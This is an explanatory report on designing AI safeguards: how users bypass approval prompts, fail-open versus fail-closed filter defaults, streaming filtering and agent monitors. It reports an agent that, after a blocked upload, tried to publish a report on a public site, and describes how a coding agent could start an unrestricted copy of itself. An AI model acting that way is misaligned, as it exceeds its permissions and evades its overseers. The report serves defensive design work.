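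Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update. Cloudflare now sends most configuration changes to a small share of traffic first, monitors the results and automatically reverses changes that cause trouble. Suppose a service with 10 million requests a day releases a filter update that blocks everything, and engineers take ten minutes to reverse it. Releasing the update to all traffic would block about 69,000 requests, compared with about 700 if it went to only 1% of traffic.

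Monitoring has to count refusals as well as errors. A filter that wrongly blocks every message may still return a valid response each time, so the error count would stay at zero while the update spread to everyone.

Staging also delays protection against new attacks. With five stages of ten minutes each, the last customers would get a new rule 40 minutes after the first. Cloudflare had sent bot management updates everywhere at once because attackers change tactics quickly. Its staged releases often start with customers on free plans, who bear more of the risk from faulty updates.

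Gradual release would not have prevented the Firefox outage, because the certificate expired for everyone at the same moment. A test machine with its clock set forward could have revealed the problem in advance.

### Repairing a safeguard that blocks its own repair

In both companies' outages, the safeguard obstructed the people trying to fix it. Cloudflare has since created backup ways for staff to reach 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. Emergency access bypasses a safeguard, so the operator has to restrict it and record each use.

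Customers without a planned fallback may improvise one. After the November outage, Krebs on Security listed questions for companies that had routed traffic around Cloudflare, including whether they planned to undo their emergency changes or had made them permanent.

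## How people work around safeguards that block them

When a safeguard keeps blocking legitimate work, some users switch it off, approve whatever it flags, or move to a tool without one. They then lose its protection even when it is working. Failing closed during outages can therefore reduce protection overall if it leads enough users to avoid the check.

### Why a workaround outlasts the task

A workaround usually takes effort once and saves time on every later task. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) reported that workers in German metalworking firms took about 12 minutes on average to disable a machine guard. If a guard delays a worker by a minute each time, the worker recovers those 12 minutes after avoiding 12 delays. Switching off a software safeguard may take a single click, so the worker can recover that time the first time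 they avoid a delay.

If each refusal has a 2% chance of leading a user to adopt a workaround, as in the earlier worked example, half of all users will have adopted one after about 35 refusals. The chance probably also rises over time, because users who have seen many harmless requests blocked will expect the next block to be a mistake too.

Restoring a disabled safeguard takes effort and has no immediate benefit. Apfeld and colleagues collected details of about 200 machines with disabled guards. When workers had disabled a guard for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it disabled during automatic running in 69% of cases, although about 90% of all the changes were quick to undo.

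A later survey suggests that fewer workarounds become permanent. For *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024), the German accident insurers' association, DGUV, asked 839 people, mostly safety specialists, about the machines in their firms. On average, they estimated that workers disabled guards temporarily on 17.2% of machines and permanently on 10%. By that estimate, slightly more than a third of the workarounds were permanent.

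A stricter safeguard can protect less than a milder one if more people switch it off. Suppose one filter stops 95% of harmful actions but 40% of users have switched it off, while another stops 80% and only 5% have switched it off. If harmful actions are equally common among all users, the first filter stops 57% of them and the second stops 76%.

### How users respond to permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a shell command, a typed instruction that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

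In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python. A rule for Python is nearly as broad as allowing every shell command, because a Python program can run other commands.

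Most prompts were probably about safe commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although people can also reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

These approval prompts appear because the safeguard blocks too much, not because a check could not be completed. But an outage that sent every action to the user for approval would produce the same stream of mostly harmless prompts.

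### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic also compared human reviewers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

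The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the disagreements make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automatic check for every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat.

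Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so developers working on real projects may do better than 13.6%. The setting doesn't explain the decline during a session as easily, because it stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The article also gives no false-refusal rate for the automatic check in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

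Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode.

### OpenAI's account and independent surveys

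OpenAI describes the same problem in its own coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that "approval friction harms security". Some users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works. Others write rules that are too broad, and a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Still others approve commands they don't fully understand.

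One user had permanently allowed a command that starts Codex in "yolo" mode, meaning without approval prompts. Restrictions on the first copy of Codex would then do little, because it could start a second copy that runs without those prompts. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many users switched to Full Access, so their account supports Anthropic's explanation but not its percentages. OpenAI was also introducing an automatic replacement for its approval prompts.

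Researchers outside the two companies have found similar behaviour in smaller samples. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully.

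Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever is in that script. These are counts of reported problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

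### Seat belts, machine guards and hospital barcodes

Older safeguards provide longer records of the same behaviour. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reviews a device that stopped American cars from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied scanners that check whether a hospital patient is about to receive the right drug. With the German machine guards, that makes three cases with measured or estimated rates:

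| Safeguard | Rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 US cars | Belt use of 59–67% at first, against 28% in 1973 cars with a buzzer, then a decline as drivers disconnected it | Too much blocking |
| Machine guards, Germany, 2006 | About 37% of guards disabled permanently or temporarily | Too much blocking |
| Medication barcodes, four US hospitals, December 2005 | Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients | Missing verdicts |

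The seat belt interlock usually detected unfastened belts correctly, but it blocked drivers who only wanted to idle the engine or move the car a few metres. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, weight sensors could also mistake a bag of groceries for a passenger and prevent the car from starting. A bypass button was supposed to help in such cases, but it sometimes failed. In some cars, drivers could defeat the system by unplugging one connector.

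In 1974, in response to public resentment of seat belt interlocks, Congress barred the road safety regulator from requiring them and let drivers and dealers remove existing ones. The regulator replaced them with a brief light and chime, which had almost no effect. In a study of rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

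The machine guards also worked as designed. A typical guard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. But workers often need to see or reach a moving part, especially when setting up a machine or clearing a fault. Among machines whose guards workers had disabled for set-up or automatic running, Apfeld and colleagues found that 30–40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard on. The 37% in the table is an average of estimates by 940 people, not a count of guards. Safety specialists employed by the firms put the figure at just under a third.

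Hospital barcode scanning is the closest match to an AI check that returns no verdict. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the system raises an alert if they don't match the prescription. If the scan fails, the nurse can override it and enter a reason, so the safeguard fails open and leaves a record. Koppel and colleagues classified 31,772 medication overrides. In 24,620 cases the barcode would not scan and no cause was specified, in 5,062 the drug had no readable barcode, and in 575 the equipment had failed. These make up 95% of the total, although nurses entered the reasons themselves and may sometimes have picked the easiest option from a menu.

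Some workarounds in the hospitals were more dangerous than an override. To avoid scanning wristbands that were damaged or hard to reach, staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to door frames, carts and their own belts. Scanning a copy produces a normal match even if the nurse is standing beside the wrong patient. The check then gives a wrong result instead of none, and nothing unusual appears in the log. Workarounds of this general kind remained a concern in 2024, when the patient-safety organisation ECRI put them in its annual top ten, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

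Safeguards that fail to return a verdict need different repairs from safeguards that block too much. Hospitals could reduce failed scans with better batteries, wristbands and labels, without changing what the system allowed. Similar repairs would not have helped the machine workers, because their guards were blocking jobs they had to do.

### Why some blocks hold

A safeguard can still help when some people work around it. Drivers of cars with seat-belt interlocks were at first about twice as likely to wear belts as drivers of cars with buzzers. In the four hospitals, staff apparently responded to 23,828 mismatch alerts in one year by changing the drug or the patient instead of overriding the system. A designer could therefore argue for strict blocking and accept that some users will work around it.

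People tend to disable safeguards less often when the safeguards interfere less with their work. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly disabled movable guards such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody reaches in but don't obstruct the view. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most tampering to guards that don't suit how people operate the machine.

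Supervision also seems to matter. DGUV reports that workers had permanently disabled guards on 10.9% of machines in firms where a manager had tolerated it at least once, and on 5.7% in firms where none had. This is a correlation, and pressure to produce more could explain both the tolerance and the tampering. Similarly, seat belt use in 2002 was 80% in US states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing one, and 69% in other states. The Transportation Research Board considers enforced belt laws one of the most effective measures, whereas early publicity campaigns alone had little effect.

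Knowing the risks may not make people review actions more carefully. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were aware of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. The more aware developers may have used agents more, and so learned more about both the risks and the approval prompts.

A block is also harder to avoid if the user doesn't control the mechanism. The Transportation Research Board notes that people are less likely to disable a device in a rental car than in their own. In a study done before the interlock was mandatory, a third of rental drivers said they would disconnect one in their own car.

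By the same reasoning, a content filter in a provider's data centre should be harder to bypass than a permission prompt on a developer's laptop. But users of a hosted chatbot can switch to another one, and the provider's logs would show only that they left. If users have alternatives, a low rate of visible workarounds is not good evidence that a block is effective.

### Reducing false refusals

The first remedy is to block fewer legitimate actions. OpenAI applied this to an automatic code reviewer, described by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They accepted that the reviewer would miss slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass tools that are slow or noisy. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected costs:

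*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right.

When a safeguard fails closed, some false refusals come from missing verdicts, and the operator can reduce these without letting anything harmful through. If retries recovered nine in ten of the missing verdicts in the first section's example, the share of harmless messages blocked would fall from 2.98% to about 2.1%.

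OpenAI reduced interruptions much further by reviewing actions automatically. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of those 7 cases, so only 3 actions led to a question for the user.

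*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users whose attention declined at an assumed rate with each prompt, and concluded that reducing prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of constructed cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security.

### Emergency overrides that expire

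Some blocks will still be wrong, and a user with an urgent need should not have to dismantle the safeguard to get past one. An emergency override lets the user continue under controlled conditions. The cases above suggest several requirements:

- Record who used it, for which action and why.
- Limit it to that action.
- End it automatically after a short time.
- Test it regularly, including while the safeguard is broken.

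Workers have left machine guards disabled after finishing a task, and a bypass that expires automatically addresses this problem. If a developer needs unrestricted access for one hour in a 40-hour week, a permanent bypass leaves the agent unguarded for 40 times as long as necessary. The failure of bypass buttons in 1974 cars is a reason to test bypasses too.

Recording the reasons for overrides helps operators find the cause of the problem. The hospital systems prompted nurses to explain each override, and Koppel and colleagues used the explanations to guide further observations and interviews. After finding battery failures, one hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines. Operators can also use the logs to see when overrides have become routine, as they had in these hospitals, where nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications.

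Operators shouldn't turn frequent overrides or approvals into permanent permission without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticizes "always allow" options, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

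Anthropic limits the effect of old workarounds by ignoring the broadest standing rules while auto mode is on. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again if the user switches to another mode.

An override can also help an attacker, so it may need to exclude the most dangerous actions. Auto mode's classifier is supposed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. A user with a legitimate reason has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode is a workaround that also removes the automatic check from every later action until the user remembers to switch back. An override that covers one action and requires a colleague's approval would avoid that.

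### Safe alternatives that take less effort

Koppel and colleagues concluded that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". For machine guards, this could mean a special operating mode that lets a worker watch the process safely with the door open. For coding agents, it can mean a sandbox like the one described in Anthropic's documentation, where commands run without prompts as long as they stay within permitted folders and network addresses. If an agent tries to reach a new address, the user gets a prompt and can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently.

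A sandbox removes most reasons to bypass safeguards only if users can do their normal work inside it. If developers constantly need network addresses that it blocks, they will go back to granting permanent permissions. The sandbox also has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, and one that could change system files might give itself network access.

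*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared letting users write their own rules with having them approve each action and with automatic review. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 113 participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Offering ready-made limits may work better. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that made it easier to grant limited permissions. Participants granted them 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, but the study had only 16 participants.

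When a safeguard blocks an AI agent, the agent can look for a safe alternative itself. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. But it can also find a harmful workaround. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Both companies therefore limit how many times an agent can retry. OpenAI stops the agent after repeated denials. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which brings back the prompts that users tend to click through.

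## Choosing the default for content filters

A chatbot usually has two content filters, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer. The model is also trained to refuse some requests. If a filter returns no verdict and the system lets the content through, how much harm results therefore depends on which of the other safeguards still work.

### What is left when a layer is missing

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for companies that build applications on OpenAI's models. It handles a request in three steps:

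1. An input filter classifies the user's message. If the message is too harmful under the customer's settings, Azure returns an error and the model never runs.
2. The model answers or refuses, depending on its training.
3. An output filter classifies the answer. If the answer is too harmful, Azure withholds it or cuts it short.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filters grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale from "safe" to "high". Optional classifiers check for known text, such as song lyrics, and for jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model break its rules.

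Suppose the input filter misses 5% of harmful messages, the model answers 20% of those that reach it, and the output filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the layers fail independently, the results are:

| Missing verdict | Protection left | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both filters and the model's refusals | 0.1% |
| Input filter | Refusals and output filter | 2% |
| Output filter | Input filter and refusals | 1% |
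| Both filters | Refusals only | 20% |

Losing both the input and output filters is far worse than losing either one, and a single outage could disable both. Azure's input and output filters both use classification models from the same product, Azure AI Content Safety.

The 2% is probably too low. The input filter is the layer that looks for jailbreaks, so without it the model receives more messages designed to defeat its refusals. The output filter can catch harm that is visible only in the answer. For example, a harmless question may lead the model to reveal someone's personal data. A user can also spread a harmful request over several messages. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an earlier version of the documentation, says that Azure checks the latest user message for the main categories, so it may miss a request that looks harmful only as a whole.

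### Azure's default and how to change it

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response still has the success code 200 and contains the model's answer. The only sign of a problem is an error object in the "content_filter_results" field. In Microsoft's example, the error object contains the message "The contents are not filtered".

An application that ignores this object keeps Azure's fail-open default. It doesn't help to check the status code or "finish_reason", the field that records why the answer ended. That field is "content_filter" when the filter cuts an answer short, but in the outage example it is "length", the same value as for any answer that reaches its length limit.

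Azure does at least report the missing verdict with each affected answer, unlike OpenAI's Guardrails library, which by default returns the same result for a failed check as for a clean one. The application can use this to fail closed:

```
if content_filter_results is absent or contains "error":
    hold the answer, or refuse
else if finish_reason is "content_filter":
    show the message for blocked content
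else:
    show the answer
```

Treating an absent filter result as a failed check protects against changes in the response format. Earlier documentation called the "content_filter_results" field "content_filter_result". A program that looked for an error only under the old name would miss one reported under the new name and show the unfiltered answer.

Before using this rule, the developer should confirm that clean answers include filter results, because otherwise the application would refuse everything. One of Microsoft's examples shows a clean answer without them, although the earlier documentation says that newer versions of the interface always return them. An application that requests several answers at once also has to check each one.

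Microsoft describes the outage under a heading about the model's answers and gives no separate example for the input filter. Azure reports the filter results for the user's message in another field, "prompt_filter_results", and a careful developer would check that field for errors too.

Customers can test their code by replaying Microsoft's example response to their own application and confirming that the answer doesn't appear on the screen, since they can't crash Azure's filter.

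Azure returns the answer along with the error, so the application can send the text to a backup filter and release it if it passes. This saves the time and money of running the model again.

### Other cloud filters and gateways

Amazon Bedrock, a similar service from AWS, offers filters called guardrails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains when a guardrail checks each part of an answer, but not what happens if the guardrail fails.

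Companies that reach Bedrock through a gateway can choose there whether to fail open or closed. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that returns code 403 when the guardrail finds banned content. If the call to Bedrock fails and the customer has disabled failing open, the gateway returns code 503. Because the codes differ, outages and blocks are easy to count separately. The example configuration for API7's AISIX gateway in *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* applies the guardrail to both messages and answers and sets "fail_open" to false.

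With the defaults for Google's Model Armor and AISIX from earlier, the documented behaviour is:

| Filter | When no verdict arrives | What the application can see |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's built-in filter | The answer goes out unfiltered | Code 200 with an error object |
| Model Armor, called by the application | The application decides | "EXECUTION_SKIPPED", or a failure status |
| Model Armor in Google's agent platform | The platform skips screening in most outages | Perhaps nothing, except for quota and permission errors |
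| Bedrock guardrail behind MuleSoft's gateway | The customer decides | Code 503, if failing open is disabled |
| AISIX gateway | The gateway blocks, unless the operator has set it to fail open | A refusal labelled "blocked", with a separate error field |

The two filters built into a hosting platform fail open. Neither company gives a reason, but a provider that failed closed would turn each filter outage into an outage for every customer, including those whose applications carry little risk. The provider also doesn't know what each application is for, whereas the customer does.

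This arrangement gives the riskier default to customers who never read the documentation. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 argument applies here, since developers who forget to handle a missing verdict will hear no complaints. A provider could avoid the problem by asking each customer to choose when setting up the model, as AWS does in its control panel for oversize requests to its firewall.

### Text that arrives before its verdict

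Most chatbots *stream* their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing. The filter then has to check an unfinished answer, and the designer has to decide whether users may read text before the filter has checked it.

Azure and Bedrock both *buffer* the text by default. They collect a piece of the answer, check it and then release it. The user sees no new text while a check is running, so buffering fails closed until the check times out. If Azure's outage default also applies to streamed answers, Azure then releases the text unfiltered.

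Both services also offer *asynchronous filtering*, which sends text to the user immediately and checks it in the background. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and then stops the stream. AWS blocks the rest of the answer once the guardrail finds a problem, but gives no limit on how much text can get through first.

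The user can therefore read unchecked text even when the filter is working normally. A thousand characters is about 170 words of English, which can contain a home address or the most dangerous step in a set of instructions. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter result that stops the answer covers characters 65 to 1,056, so the user may already have received most of the song.

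An application can also withdraw text it has already displayed, which Microsoft recommends for asynchronous filtering. Withdrawal shortens the time harmful text is visible, but it doesn't help if the user has copied the text, a voice assistant has read it aloud, or another program has acted on it.

| Method | While the check is running | If the verdict never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | The user waits | The time limit decides |
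| Asynchronous filtering | The user can read the text | The text stays |
| Withdrawal after a "block" verdict | The user can read the text | The text stays |
| Withdrawal unless an "allow" verdict arrives in time | The user can read the text | The application removes it |

Only the last kind of withdrawal fails closed, and it does so after a delay. An application can implement it using "check_offset", a number Azure returns to show how far into the text the filter has finished checking. The application can compare this with the amount it has displayed and pause if the gap exceeds 1,000 characters.

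The application also has to keep reading the stream until it closes. In Microsoft's sample of a clean answer, the last verdict arrives after the message that marks the end of the model's text. A program that disconnected at that message would miss the verdict on the final part of the text.

Microsoft suggests buffering for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests asynchronous filtering for uses such as internal programming tools, where speed is critical and the application has other safety controls. In 2023, Microsoft allowed asynchronous filtering only for customers it had approved, because some harmful text might get through. Now any customer can turn it on.

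Some developers turn on asynchronous filtering to fix a display problem. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the programming toolkit AI SDK, relays users' advice to switch the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter" when answers arrive slowly and in large chunks. This is a workaround like those in the previous section, except that the developer may not realise it affects safety. The page also suggests a function that smooths the display without changing the filter.

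A system can avoid some of the delay without releasing text early. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, describes a mode that runs the check while the model generates an answer, and holds the answer until the check finishes. If the model needs five seconds, the filter can use all five without making the user wait longer. A filter that would have timed out after two seconds may then finish. The drawback is that the company pays for answers it never shows.

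Checking a streamed answer in smaller pieces makes a missing verdict more likely. Bedrock's agents apply a guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A 2,000-character answer therefore takes 40 checks by default, but only 2 at an interval of 1,000 characters. If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of returning no verdict, about 3.9% of answers would have at least one missing verdict at the default interval, compared with 0.2% at the longer one. An application that fails closed and streams in small pieces should therefore retry a missing check before it cuts off the answer.

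### Legitimate questions that filters have blocked

False refusals by a working filter show what failing closed would do to many more people during an outage. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a voice assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccination from public-health documents. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?" But Azure's filter blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" and "So this vaccine doesn't cause autism?" before the model could answer.

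These patients needed a correction and didn't get one. The cause is unclear, because medical misinformation isn't among the categories that Microsoft lists for its filters. People who replied on Microsoft's forum guessed that the wording had triggered the filter. One suggested having the application rewrite such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to Azure. That might work, but it could also remove the wording that the filter uses to detect harmful requests.

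Rota adds that the blocked questions unexpectedly triggered the application's fallback procedure. Azure returns code 400 with the label "content_filter" for a blocked message, so the application can distinguish a block from an outage. A better response to this code for a vaccination service would be a prepared answer about autism, or at least a link to one.

Other Azure customers have reported similar problems. Müller (2025) wrote that the filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions, although only licensed clinicians used the service and the patients had consented. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a customer reported that the filter blocked harmless phrases far more often in French than in English, even though French is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested the filters. These are individual complaints, so they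 don't show how often false refusals occur.

Stricter filters can lead to more complaints. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that many users of its Claude Fable 5 model had complained that the safeguards were "overly broad". Anthropic mentioned this as a sign of the safeguards' strength, but complaints are evidence only of false refusals. A filter can block too many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones. Anthropic's better evidence was that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that broadly bypassed them.

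### A choice by category for one service

If every content filter had the same default, a failed check for rudeness would be handled the same way as a failed check for weapon instructions. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot, built on a general-purpose model, that answers customers' questions about medicines. Separate filters check for severe misuse, such as making a poison or culturing a pathogen; medium risks, such as unsafe doses; and tone.

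If one check returns no verdict, the chatbot can allow the message, block it or switch to a degraded mode. In degraded mode it shows passages from approved leaflets instead of writing new answers. Assume the same values as for the weaker model in the earlier example, a tenth of the harm and 30% of the loss from a refusal. A refusal costs $0.10 whichever check is missing, because it turns away the same customers. The other values are also invented, and the losses follow from the decision rule given earlier:

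| Missing check | Share of harmful messages | Harm from each | Loss from allowing | Loss from blocking | Loss from degraded mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| Medium risk | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.04 |
| Tone | 1 in 100 | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.10 | $0.03 |

The chain should therefore block the message when the check for severe misuse is missing, use degraded mode when a check for medium risks is missing, and allow the message when only the tone check is missing.

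**Severe misuse.** The chatbot holds the message for a few seconds while it retries the check or tries a backup. If it still has no verdict, it refuses and says that a safety check is unavailable. It shouldn't say that the message broke the rules, because most people who see the refusal will have asked something harmless. Blocking has only a small advantage over degraded mode here. If the leaflets let through less than 7% of the harm instead of 10%, degraded mode would be better for severe misuse as well.

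In a medium-risk case, a customer who asks about paracetamol and a cold remedy gets the leaflet's section on maximum doses. The chatbot can also show the number of a poison or crisis line on every page, since this doesn't require a verdict from the filter.

If the tone check can't be completed, the chatbot answers normally and logs the missing verdict so that staff can check the conversation later. The chain has to store the text itself, because Microsoft doesn't store messages or answers for content filtering. Health questions are private, so the chain should delete the text once it has been checked.

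When a check can't be completed, the system shouldn't respond more strictly than it would if the check had found a problem. If the chain only makes a note when the tone check finds a rude answer, there is no reason to block answers when that check is down. Microsoft's Azure makes a similar distinction for working filters, letting customers choose for some risks between "annotate", which labels the content and lets it through, and "annotate and block".

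Customers can also set a severity threshold for each category. The "low" setting blocks the most because it flags everything of low severity or above. Microsoft's page describes this setting as the least restrictive, but the earlier documentation correctly calls it the strictest.

Separate defaults are useful only if the checks can fail separately. In Azure's outage example, one error object replaces the results for every category. If the pharmacy chain used Azure's filter for all three checks, an outage would disable them all, and the chatbot would have to block everything. If the chain ran the check for severe misuse on its own servers, that check would usually keep working during the outage, and the chatbot could continue in degraded mode.

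Messages that are too long for the filter should get the strict default in every category, because the sender caused the missing verdict. Users may be able to cause missing verdicts on answers too. If a user found a kind of request that made Azure's output filter run late, the fail-open default would give that user unfiltered answers on demand. An operator can watch for this by counting each account's missing verdicts.

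### Holding back a model until its filters improve

A developer faces a similar choice before it releases a model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described steps the company had taken to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One was to pause the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

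Anthropic's classifiers were running and returning verdicts, but the company didn't consider them accurate enough for a more capable model. It blocked the model's release until it had evidence that the model would be safe with those classifiers in place.

A filter that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next. If a successful misuse of the new model does ten times as much harm, a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests must cut its miss rate to 0.5% to keep the expected harm the same. This assumes that attackers make the same number of attempts and that the new model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the old one.

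Users also lose less when a company blocks a release than when it blocks a service. If a filter fails closed during an outage, they can't use the chatbot at all, but during a release pause they can still use the older models and miss only the improvement. The company itself bears more of the loss from a pause, and Amodei called such delays costly. A pause has less benefit if attackers can get the same help from another company's model.

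Anthropic also used something like a degraded mode. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The release pause is separate from a training delay announced in the same essay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

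Anthropic's release pause keeps the model unreleased until the filters improve. If the pause instead ended on a fixed date, it would fail open after a delay, because the model would be released even if the filters were no better. However, the quoted passage gives no miss rate that the classifiers have to reach, and the standard is what Anthropic believes is necessary. The company can therefore end the pause by deciding that its filters are good enough, and outsiders would need its test results to judge whether they are.

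## Choosing the default for AI agents' permission checks, sandboxes and monitors

An AI agent can delete a folder, send an email or pay an invoice before anyone has seen what it is doing, whereas a chatbot's unfiltered answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it. Developers use three kinds of safeguard to limit this risk. A permission check allows or blocks an action before it runs, a sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that the action can reach, and a monitor reads a record of what the agent has done.

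### What a monitor can still stop

A permission check can hold an action until it is approved or denied, but a monitor that reads logs can stop only the actions that come after the one it flags, even when it works perfectly.

Suppose an agent runs a command every five seconds, and a monitor checks its log once a minute, taking 20 seconds each time. The monitor flags a harmful command an average of 50 seconds after it runs, and the agent runs about ten more commands in that time. That may be soon enough to stop an agent that is copying a customer database record by record, but not one that deletes the database with a single command.

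Monitors can also find problems that a check on one action would miss, because they cover many actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding several safeguards, including monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

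If a monitor crashes, the agent keeps running, just as traffic keeps flowing when a passive network monitor crashes. To make the monitor fail closed, the designer can stop the agent whenever the monitor has gone two minutes without confirming that it is still reading the log. In the example, where the agent runs 12 commands a minute, an outage would then leave about 24 commands unread, instead of 720 an hour. Each confirmation should name a recent action that the monitor has read, because a program can be running without checking anything.

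### How Claude Code handles a missing verdict

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most of the user's approval prompts. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 gives the order in which Claude Code decides on an action:

1. The user's own rules allow or block the actions they match, or bring up a prompt.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files in its working folder.
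3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network access.

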